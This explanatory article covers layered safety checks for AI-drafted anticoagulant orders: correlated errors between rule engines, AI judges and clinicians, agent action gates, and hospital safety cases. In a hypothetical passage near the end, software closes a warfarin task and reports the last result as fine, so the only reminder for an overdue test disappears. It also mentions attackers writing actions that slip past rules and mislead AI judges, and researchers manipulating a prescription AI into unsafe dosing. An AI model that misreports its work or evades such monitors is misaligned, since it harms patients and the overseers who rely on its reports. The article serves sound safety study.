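Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults behind correlated failures. Using different methods can help more. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by diverse methods and showed that this lowers the probability of joint failure, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. For example, a rule can easily check a dose that depends on kidney function, while a language model can easily find an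 ulcer mentioned in a letter. If the hard cases differ enough, two methods can fail together even less often than the product of their failure rates.

### Gates for AI agents

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a preprint from October 2026, tests this idea outside medicine, on gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as deleting a database or publishing a password. It uses a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four AI judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). They all checked the same 1,119 actions, of which 560 were labeled as ones the gate should block.

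| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses expected | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The corresponding values of φ are about −0.02 and 0.43. The rule layer and the judge missed the same actions about as often as multiplying their miss rates predicts, while the two judges did so almost five times as often as predicted.

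Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers, which is the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate:

Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, g is 10.5% and ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. For the rules and the judge, the value is 2.1. When miss rates differ, the value is slightly above 1 even if the layers' misses overlap completely, so Yang reports that minimum alongside each result.

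With stricter scoring, which counts an escalation as a miss, any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers. The rule layer and any one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09, more than all four judges, which were worth only 1.65.

A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but another layer caught. Summed over the four groups, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud computing lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own but still added nine catches.

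Independence is also of limited use if a layer misses many unsafe cases. On a collection of cloud and identity-management actions, which the default rules didn't target, the rule layer missed 52.9% (46 of 87). It missed only about 6% on the other two collections, but developers had tuned or patched the rules on those. The hospital equivalent would be using a rule engine with good rules for enoxaparin to check chemotherapy. A layer that misses half of the unsafe cases will pass about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two are independent.

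#### Counting escalations

The judges could also answer "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions this way, far more than the other layers did. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if escalations count as catches, and 9.8% if they count as misses. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on this choice, and each time, counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most. For example, GPT-5.5 was credited with catching 21 actions that all three Claude models missed, but eight of those catches were escalations.

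Yang's study had no human layer, so it can't show which way of counting is right. In a hospital, that depends on how often approvers catch the unsafe drafts sent to them. If they missed half, a reviewer like GPT-5.5 would have an effective miss rate of 5.6%, halfway between the two figures.

#### Why this isn't proof of independence

The rules and the judge miss the same cases almost exactly as often as they would if their misses were independent, but Yang writes that independence "was not established". They missed only seven cases in common, which may be too few to detect a correlation.

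Yang therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any substantial correlation. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the judge misses a case when the rules miss it, divided by the odds when the rules catch it. A ratio of 1 means that the misses are unrelated, and Yang required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge met this standard. For three of them, the interval would have been too wide even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. A looser test required φ to be between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did a pair of judges whose errors were clearly correlated, so Yang discarded the test.

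Another reason for caution is that the rules and all three collections come from the same project. On a set of risky commands from another team, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. It is also unclear how much of the overlap between judges comes from hard cases, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted misses.

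The models changed during the study. Of 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5, the provider's system sent 50 to the older Opus 4.8, and for 36 of those, only one field in the log showed the switch. Yang repeated the tests with fixed model versions. The judges' miss rates changed considerably, but under strict scoring two judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. So the difference between the two kinds of pair seems more stable than any single layer's accuracy.

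The biggest obstacle to applying these results in a hospital is the source of the facts that the rules use. Yang's rules read the action directly, without any model output. In Lyu and colleagues' chatbot checker, a language model supplied fifteen of the sixteen facts. If the AI reviewer is a similar model, both models may misread the same sentence, and the rule engine will then fail on the same draft as the reviewer, however good its rules are.

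### Errors that language models share

The overlap between Yang's judges is consistent with larger studies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. This agreement rate differs from φ, which measures how often two models are wrong on the same question. For reviewers that can only pass or block a draft, the agreement rate would always be 100%, because two wrong verdicts on the same draft must match.

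Models from the same company shared slightly more errors, by about 2 percentage points on that set. Accuracy mattered more than the developer did, and the more accurate two models were, the more their wrong answers coincided, even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found a similar trend when it compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. If the trend continues, upgrading both the drafting model and the AI reviewer could reduce each one's errors but increase the share they have in common.

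Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between judges was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

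Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

With a correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, adding more similar judges can't make the panel equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In a second set of items, the best judge alone was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the majority vote.

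Human annotators' errors also overlap, but less than the models' do. Kohli's figures were 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for people and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. A verdict counts as wrong here if it differs from the majority of people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

#### Does another vendor help?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges that picked the better of two answers. The errors of leading commercial models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the answers, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

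Yang's result for vendors was similar. He added a DeepSeek model as a fifth judge, and its pairs with the other judges were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers under strict scoring, hardly more than the pairs of Claude models. Together, these studies suggest that changing vendors alone will do little to reduce shared errors.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap in errors, a correlation of 0.07, between leading commercial models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the small models were wrong on about 34% of the answers, compared with 11% for the leading models. By the joint miss formula, two leading models from different companies would both be wrong on about 5.3% of the answers, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8%, so the extra independence barely makes up for the lower accuracy.

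Another option is to use a judge with a different design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. They are much cheaper than language models that write out their judgments, but they make many of the same errors. When Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The Decider is itself an adapted language model, so its design differs less from theirs than its output suggests.

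None of these studies used a clinical task like checking an anticoagulant order, although one of Rao and Callison-Burch's nine test sets consisted of chatbot replies to health questions. A hospital shouldn't copy a φ of 0.4 into its own calculations or assume a φ of 0 for two language models, even if different companies make them.

### Clinician and model

An approver can correct a wrong draft only if they would have made a better decision themselves. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit to find out how often this is true. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores the clinicians' and model's answers against a reference standard it set beforehand.

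Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with invented results for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Deferring to the model would introduce errors in the 60 cases where only the model is wrong, but the model could help in the 80 where only the clinician is wrong. Neither is likely to notice the 15 errors they share. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. The observed rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times as high, although the correlation between their errors (φ) is only about 0.10.

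A hospital that knew only the two accuracies, 90.5% and 92.5%, could not tell how many errors the clinician and the model share. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 75, and at 75 the model would be wrong only where the clinician is also wrong.

#### How many cases an audit needs

With 15 shared errors, the 95% confidence interval for the shared error rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the rate exceeds a limit such as 1.2 times the expected rate, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the interval includes the limit. At the error rates in the example, even a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

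A 20,000-case audit would take clinicians more than 3,300 hours at ten minutes per case, roughly the pace of the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial. That doesn't include establishing the right answers. Amoei and colleagues also want a new audit after every material change of model version, which few hospitals could staff.

It gets harder to show that checks fail independently as errors get rarer. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concluded that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failures at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

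A hospital mainly needs to know that shared errors are rare enough, so it may not need to prove independence. A smaller audit can help show that they are. The hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases suggests that the shared error rate is no higher than about 2.5%, although it can't settle whether the errors are independent. Two accurate readers whose errors overlap somewhat can also be safer than two less accurate readers whose errors are independent. If both miss 5% with a φ of 0.3, they jointly miss 1.7%. If both miss 15% with a φ of 0, they jointly miss 2.25%.

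Harm that affects about 1% of cases would appear only about ten times in 1,000 cases, which Amoei and colleagues describe as a minimum for detecting the problem at all. Because a shared error about a blood clot matters more than one about a cold, they recommend a separate, stricter limit for serious harm.

#### Do people and models err differently?

Physicians and language models probably differ more in their errors than language models differ from one another. Amoei and colleagues cite a study by Zöller and colleagues (2025) that found this pattern when comparing physicians and models on the same 2,133 written cases. People get tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while models invent facts and change their answers when the same information comes in a different order.

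But there is some overlap. Another study that Amoei and colleagues cite found that, in breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI. Language models have learned from text that clinicians wrote, so they may reproduce some of the clinicians' bad habits. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published a four-way table like the one above for its own clinicians and a language model.

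The audit tests clinicians who haven't seen the model's answer, but approvers in a layered system nearly always have. In Qazi and colleagues' study, physicians scored lower when the recommendations contained errors, so the draft's errors and the approver's probably overlap more than the audit shows. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians who are using the model. They also warn that the overlap can grow over time, either because clinicians learn to defer to the model or because a new version corrects only the errors that clinicians would have caught.

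### What another check adds

Suppose the invented hospital has an AI reviewer that misses 20 of its 200 unsafe drafts and wants to add one more check. The table uses Yang's figures for the AI and rule layers, so it illustrates how overlap changes the result and doesn't predict what would happen on a ward. In the table, φ is 0.43 for a second reviewer and 0 for rules.

| Added check | Its own miss rate | Unsafe drafts that still get through |
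|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Second AI reviewer | 10% | about 10 |
| Rule engine on familiar cases | 13% | about 3 |
| Rule engine on unfamiliar cases | 53% | about 11 |
| Approver | two thirds of the drafts that the reviewer passes | about 13 |

Adding a second AI reviewer halves the misses, even though its errors overlap with those of the first, and may well be worth a few cents per patient. But adding a rule engine that misses more than half of all unsafe drafts does almost as well, because its misses overlap less with the first reviewer's. A hospital with one AI reviewer and few rules would probably gain more from writing rules for its most dangerous drugs than from paying for a second model. Once those rules exist, it should aim new ones at drafts that the reviewer has missed, because Yang's cloud rules show that a rule set can score better on its own without catching any more of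 those drafts.

The approver's row looks the weakest, but it comes from Biro's small simulation and covers only unsafe drafts that a reader could spot on the page. Another AI reviewer is unlikely to catch a false letter like the one in the example, so adding a person is most valuable for errors that come from the record, provided that person has time to look beyond the record.

Extra checks also stop more safe drafts. If two reviewers each wrongly block 5% of the hospital's 9,800 safe drafts and either can stop an order, they will block about 955 when their errors are independent, but only about 755 when φ is 0.43. Making reviewers more diverse to reduce misses therefore tends to increase unnecessary blocks, which the approver also has to handle.

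Several layers can also fail on the same case because of a shared cause, such as a wrong weight in the record, even when the draft isn't hard to judge. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose all three layers miss 1% of unsafe drafts for this reason, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. The joint miss rate is 1% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 1.1%. Each layer's overall miss rate is 10.9%, so multiplying those rates would give only 0.13%. Even if the layers caught every other unsafe draft, they would still miss the 1%. Weighing the patient again would reduce that share more than adding a fourth check that reads the same record. In the Charité simulation, most of the seriously wrong statements cited the misleading document, which suggests that the share from common causes can be much larger than 1% when records are unreliable.

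All of these figures come from cases that nobody had tailored to the checks being tested. Yang stresses that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and can use the same text to mislead the judges. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that correlations between individual defences don't predict what an attacker can achieve against the whole system. Someone who finds a sentence that gets a dangerous order past every layer can put it in as many referral letters as they like, and the average joint miss rate on ordinary drafts doesn't measure how often that sentence will work.

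## Arguing that the set of checks is enough

A joint miss rate covers only the drafts used to measure it. A hospital that receives few outside letters could measure a low rate and still have no protection against a false letter. Whether the checks are enough depends on what the hospital uses them for and which threats it faces in that use. Whoever decides they are enough should write down the reasons so that others can look for flaws.

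Engineers call such a document an assurance argument, or a safety case when the concern is physical harm. Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and industries from car making to health care now use them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper's main criticism is that people who write safety cases for the most powerful general-purpose AI models use the name but leave out much of the method.

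### What the argument contains

A hospital can test the claim that the checks are enough for anticoagulant orders on adult wards when a doctor who has examined the patient approves each order, but nobody can test the general claim that the checks make drafts safe. The narrower claim does not cover children, outpatients, or nights when the only doctor on duty has never met the patient. The hospital needs a separate argument to use the system in those cases.

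The team then splits the claim into smaller claims, one for each row of the threat table, and names the layers it relies on for each claim. The team shouldn't count on a layer against a threat unless someone has tested it against that threat.

Each smaller claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for placing evidence directly under a claim with no argument in between. In the hospital, a benchmark score for the AI reviewer would be evidence, but the team would still have to explain why the benchmark's cases resemble the ward's orders. The team also lists its assumptions, for example that nurses weigh every patient on admission.

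A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, where the defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up. A defeater undermines the safety argument even if the equipment is working perfectly. If the AI reviewer was tested only on patients whose letters were correct, that is a defeater for any claim about false letters.

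Some risk always remains, and a named person has to accept it. Feakins and colleagues call this person the risk owner, who can either accept the risk or spend more to reduce it. The usual British standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The medical director is a better choice of owner than the approver on shift, who can't hire staff or change the software.

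### Counting by threat instead of averaging

Suppose a hospital tests its three layers on 100 unsafe drafts. Ninety contain dose errors, and ten rely on misleading content in the record. These numbers are invented.

| | Dose errors | Misleading record content | All unsafe drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drafts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Rule engine misses | 2% | 100% | 11.8% |
| AI reviewer misses | 20% | 70% | 25% |
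| Approver misses | 40% | 60% | 42% |

Multiplying the three averages predicts about one joint miss:

100 × 0.118 × 0.25 × 0.42 = 1.2

Counting each threat separately gives a different answer:

Dose errors: 90 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.14

Misleading content: 10 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 4.2

The total is 4.3, more than three times the prediction, and 97% of it comes from misleading content. The averages don't show this because the rule engine catches dose errors so well that it looks like a strong layer overall, even though it is useless against a false letter.

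The count by threat assumes that the layers' misses are independent within each threat, which may be wrong. But the miss rates limit the total even without that assumption. Of the ten drafts with misleading content, the reviewer misses seven and the approver six, so between three and six get past both. At most 1.8 dose errors get past every layer, because the rules let only that many through. The true total is therefore between 3 and 7.8, so the 1.2 predicted from the averages is impossible.

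Averages can also lead a hospital to improve the wrong check. Suppose a new version of the AI reviewer misses 10% of dose errors instead of 20%. Its average miss rate falls from 25% to 16%, but the joint misses barely change (4.34 to 4.27). If approvers learn to check where outside statements come from and miss 50% of the misleading content instead of 60%, their average miss rate falls only from 42% to 41%, but the joint misses fall to 3.6.

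### One threat written out

On these figures, a hospital couldn't honestly claim to be protected against misleading record content, since 42% of the drafts that rest on it get past every layer. The hospital therefore adds a requirement. If an outside document rules out a bleeding problem, the approver of an anticoagulant has to see the original report or phone the hospital that wrote it. The AI reviewer flags such statements. The argument for this threat could then look like this, again with invented results:

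| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Use | Anticoagulant orders for adults on the wards, in the daytime, each approved by a doctor who has examined the patient |
| Claim | At most one in five unsafe drafts that rest on a false or outdated statement gets past all the layers |
| Layers relied on | AI reviewer and named approver |
| Layer not relied on | Rule engine, because no structured field contains the disputed fact |
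| Reasoning | The reviewer can catch a statement that another document contradicts; if no document does, the approver can still learn the truth from the source |
| Evidence | In 200 simulated cases that passed the rules, the reviewer missed 140, and approvers then missed 28 of those 140 |
| Assumptions | Approvers can get original reports within an hour; they have ten minutes for each flagged order; the simulated statements resemble real ones |
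| Residual risk | About 14% of these drafts still get through |
| Risk owner | Medical director |

The approvers judged only drafts that the reviewer had already missed, so the 14% doesn't depend on the two layers failing independently. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.9% to 19.5%, so its upper limit is just within the hospital's claim. With half as many cases and the same miss rates, the upper limit would have been 22%, too high to support the claim.

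If the wards produce 20 such drafts a year, about three reach patients, compared with about eight before the new requirement. Phoning about every outside letter could reduce the number further, but patients with clots would wait longer for treatment. The medical director has to decide whether three is as low as is reasonably practicable.

Several things could defeat the claim:

| Defeater | How the hospital would notice | Response |
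|---|---|---|
| The other hospital can't supply the report in time | Logged waiting times | A senior doctor decides without it, and the claim doesn't cover that order |
| The original report is wrong too, for example because it belongs to another patient | Later scans, incident reports | None of the layers is likely to catch this; the medical director accepts it as residual risk |
| Doctors checked more carefully in the simulation than they do on the ward | Approvers open fewer original reports for real orders | Repeat the measurement without announcing it |
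| Approvers have less than ten minutes | Workload log | Send each approver fewer orders, or withdraw the claim |
| Someone forges the letter and the report | Security tests | Make a separate argument for attacks |

The last row is there because a miss rate for honest mistakes doesn't apply to forgeries. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, so a hospital can easily write one and forget the other.

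Reviewing defeaters years later takes more than a short table. Gohar and colleagues drew 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers. They want a record of how each defeater was found, how serious it is, where it applies, what the response doesn't cover, and what should prompt another review. They also want to keep rejected challenges and the reasons for rejecting them, since rejected challenges can be as informative as accepted ones. For example, if a nurse said that night staff never phone other hospitals and the team dismissed the objection, the next team should be able to read the objection and why it was dismissed.

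### The same layers without a clinician

If the hospital removes the approver from the 100-draft example, the joint misses rise from 4.3 to 7.4. Missed dose errors rise from 0.14 to 0.36, which is still only 0.4% of the 90 dose errors. Misses from misleading content rise from 4.2 to 7, which is 70% of the ten errors of that kind.

The rule engine and the AI reviewer might therefore be enough for software that uses today's weight and creatinine to adjust the dose of a drug a doctor has already chosen. They are not enough for deciding whether a patient with letters from three hospitals should have an anticoagulant. The requirement to see the original report doesn't help there either, because nobody is available to ask for it.

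An escalation also requires a clinician to receive it. The fixed message that helped keep violation rates low at Duke told people to consult a healthcare provider, so it was useful only to those who had one.

*AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece by an emergency physician who recently joined an AI company, argues for serving patients who have no clinician. The physician writes that many Americans are choosing between AI and nothing, and that they should be able to refill birth control or get treatment for a cold sore without an appointment. The article also reports that researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose and labelling methamphetamine as safe. It notes that the US exemption for decision support software applies only when a doctor is involved.

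A shortage of doctors can change which checks count as enough. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* recommends judging limits on the software against the realistic alternatives, because withholding it can also harm people. It adds that a shortage doesn't justify unrestricted autonomy. A birth control refill service could reasonably argue on this basis that its checks are enough, but it couldn't reuse the hospital's argument, because its misleading information would come mostly from patients' own answers and nobody would examine the patients.

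### Existing practice

ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, already covers much of this on the manufacturer's side. According to *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026), the standard requires a manufacturer to identify hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone, estimate and evaluate the risks, choose and verify controls, assess the residual risk, and use what it learns during and after production. The paper gives the example of an infusion pump, where the same technical fault can have different consequences for different patients. The manufacturer of a drafting model likewise can't know how many outside letters a hospital receives or how much time its approvers have to read them.

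England's NHS has one standard for manufacturers of health IT, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that use it, DCB0160. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains both alongside ISO 14971 for organisations that deploy such systems. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 for DCB0129 and 3.2 for DCB0160, both from 2018. Manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer, manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness and keep safety documentation. Organisations that use health IT must have their own process for assessing and managing those risks.

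NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the two documents that matter most here, the hazard log and the clinical safety case. The log records each hazard, its possible effect on patients, the controls and a final assessment of the risk. The safety case then presents this analysis as a structured argument with evidence. Since the log already has an entry for each hazard, a hospital could add a count of the errors that all the controls missed. The description includes no such count, and a list of three controls next to a hazard can look reassuring even if all three fail together.

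NHS England calls the standards mandatory and says they cover clinical decision support systems, but health and care bodies currently only have to "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 created a duty to comply with information standards and allowed that duty to cover IT providers, but NHS England expects to use these stronger powers in future revisions.

The requirements are being revised. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 supported keeping them mandatory, but all also identified gaps, including AI governance and interactions between complex systems. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Low compliance is also a problem. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports on a 2026 study by Roy-Highley and colleagues that looked for its causes in the NHS. The study excluded primary care,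 so compliance there is unknown.

A hospital can't argue that its checks are enough without information from the manufacturer, such as which cases the AI reviewer was tested on. The technical specification ISO/TS 81001-2-1 (ISO, 2025) is meant to help with this. It defines a framework for assurance cases that both manufacturers and healthcare organisations can use, covering security and effectiveness as well as safety.

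#### The autonomy safety case

The standards address whether a product's risks are under control, while Liu and Liu address the narrower question of how much the software may do by itself. They propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the software may do and under which conditions, much as a hospital records which procedures a junior doctor may perform. An "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from the specific deployment and to the residual risks.

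A hospital would need a stronger case for letting software release enoxaparin orders by itself (level A3) than for letting it prepare them for a doctor (A2). Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and say A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. If the supporting conditions fail, for instance because no approver is available, the hospital must withhold, downgrade or suspend the action.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* shows how a scope of practice could rule out delegating some tasks. The lowest of its four tiers contains tasks that only a physician may lead, such as high-stakes decisions that are hard to verify or could cause irreversible harm. Deciding to give an anticoagulant to a woman with a recent bleeding ulcer fits that description, but checking the dose against her kidney function, which is part of the same order, does not.

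In the article on recoverability, the same two researchers extend the safety case to software that manages a patient over weeks. The safety case must then cover what the software may do and when it loses that permission, what it has done and left unfinished, who can step in, and how the evidence stays current. If the staff cannot supervise everything, the hospital has to narrow the software's tasks or add supervisors rather than switch off warnings. The researchers concede that these additions may add little for a single order that ends with a clinician's review. Neither proposal has been through a trial, so the support for them comes from reasoning and older experience with safety cases.

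### Objections

#### Threats that nobody listed

A count by threat covers only the threats on the list. If five more unsafe drafts come from a cause nobody thought of, and every layer lets them through, the joint misses rise from 4.3 to 9.3, and the argument doesn't cover most of them.

The article on recoverability describes a problem that a list of checks organised around single drafts could easily leave out. A patient who takes warfarin, an anticoagulant that requires regular blood tests, is travelling when a test is due. The software postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be acceptable, but closing the task can remove the only reminder, and then nobody does the test.

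Defenders of the method can reply that every judgement about safety depends on some list, and that an outsider can at least criticise a written one. Gangopadhyay and colleagues are similarly modest about software that helps engineers look for hazards. They want it to improve coverage and show what remains uncertain, not to prove that the list is complete. Such software can help, but in the studies they reviewed, language models often missed rare hazards, which people are also likely to overlook.

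The medical director can't tell from the reply how much risk is missing from the table. A hospital can estimate this only roughly and only afterwards, by counting how many of its incidents had causes that weren't listed.

#### Harms too rare to measure

If no harm occurs in n drafts, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate of harm is about 3/n. To show that false letters cause a fatal bleed in fewer than one draft in 100,000, a hospital would need about 300,000 drafts without such a death. At 10,000 drafts a month, that would take two and a half years, and the model would probably have changed several times by then.

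A hospital can instead measure the steps that lead to the death. It can measure how often outside letters are wrong, how often the reviewer misses the error, and how often approvers then miss it too. Each measurement takes hundreds of cases rather than hundreds of thousands. Feakins and colleagues also stress that tests are only part of a safety case. In their example, aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

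This is a good answer for dose errors, since a hospital can inspect the rule and test it on as many invented patients as it likes. It is less convincing for false letters, because the simulated letters are only as realistic as their writers could make them, and the main protection is a person with limited time. The final figure for deaths will still be an estimate that depends partly on judgement.

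#### Responsibility spread over more layers

When an error gets through three layers of checks, the vendor can blame the approver, the approver can cite the two checks that passed, and the hospital can blame the vendor. Adding a fourth layer gives each of them another way to shift responsibility.

An assurance argument can counter this by naming the layers that the hospital relies on for each threat and the person who accepts the remaining risk. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that writing a safety case also exposes unstated assumptions and decisions about risk. In the article on recoverability, developers supply evidence about each model version, and the health system is responsible for the safety case for its own deployment, because supervision and rescue depend on local arrangements.

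But naming an owner doesn't settle who is liable in court, as that article acknowledges. *AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office in which only four countries reported having liability standards for AI errors.

The medical director who signs the document also accepts a risk that patients bear, such as the 78-year-old's risk of a bleed. The article on recoverability recommends that patients be able to ask for human review or refuse certain kinds of delegated action, since a clinician's approval doesn't replace the patient's. This protects only patients who know that software drafted the order and are well enough to object.

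#### Arguments written after the decision

A hospital that has already paid for a system has a strong incentive to accept the argument for it. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision. They discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases hinder clear thinking and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

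To make a biased argument harder to write, the hospital can fix the acceptable miss rate before testing, ask someone outside the project to raise defeaters, and publish the defeaters it rejected. Some AI researchers also want reviewers to read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Neither point shows that a risk case would be useless to a hospital alongside its safety case.

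None of these precautions removes the incentive. The hospital or the vendor usually pays the outsider. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor documentation lets people game an audit, and a team could also fill a well-designed form with defeaters that are easy to answer. Gohar and colleagues demonstrated their format on two case studies and left user studies for later, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

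### What reopens the argument

The argument applies to the system that the hospital tested, in the setting where it tested it. Four kinds of event should reopen it:

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the drafting model or the AI reviewer | The reviewer's miss rates and the kinds of error in the drafts | The fixed test cases and the simulated letters, before the new version goes live |
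| New rule set | The rule engine's miss rates and the selection of drafts that reach the other layers | The test cases for every rule, then the reviewer and approvers on drafts that pass the new rules |
| New patient group | The mix of threats and the limits in the rules | The threat table and the count by threat |
| Unexpected incident | The threat list, or an assumption | The part of the argument that failed, and a search for other patients at risk |

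A new patient group can invalidate the argument even if every layer works as before. Suppose the hospital begins to accept many transfers, and misleading content goes from accounting for 10 of every 100 unsafe drafts to 20. With the miss rates from the original example, the joint misses double to 8.5.

Some of the work for model updates can be done in advance. Becker's Hospital Review cites FDA guidance, finalised in August 2025, on "predetermined change control plans". In these plans, a manufacturer of AI-enabled device software sets out future modifications and how it will test and monitor them. The hospital still has to repeat its own tests, because the manufacturer's plan can't cover the local approvers. Becker's also recommends revalidation after changes in workflow. Reducing the time for each approval would be such a change, since the argument about misleading content is based on ten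 minutes per approval.

Incidents are harder to handle because their cause is often unclear. Gangopadhyay and colleagues mention the TruDi surgical navigation system. After its manufacturer added AI-supported functions, people reported wrong positions and patient injuries, but the reports did not identify the AI as the cause. Such proof could take a long time, and a hospital that waited for it would delay reopening its argument. The article on recoverability therefore recommends restricting or suspending the software when a harmful pattern persists, even before the cause is known.

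A shared defect may cause no obvious incident and show up only as a gradual change across many patients, such as later escalations or more overdue blood tests. Comparing the system with its own past won't reveal a defect that was there from the start, so the same article recommends comparing it with the care of similar patients whom clinicians manage without the software.

While the safety argument is unresolved, the hospital needs a safer way of working. It could move anticoagulants from A2 back to A1, so that the software only suggests a dose and a doctor writes the order. Kallur quotes the American Medical Association's principle that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". By that standard, the software gets its old permissions back only after the tests have been repeated and the medical director has accepted the new residual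 risk.
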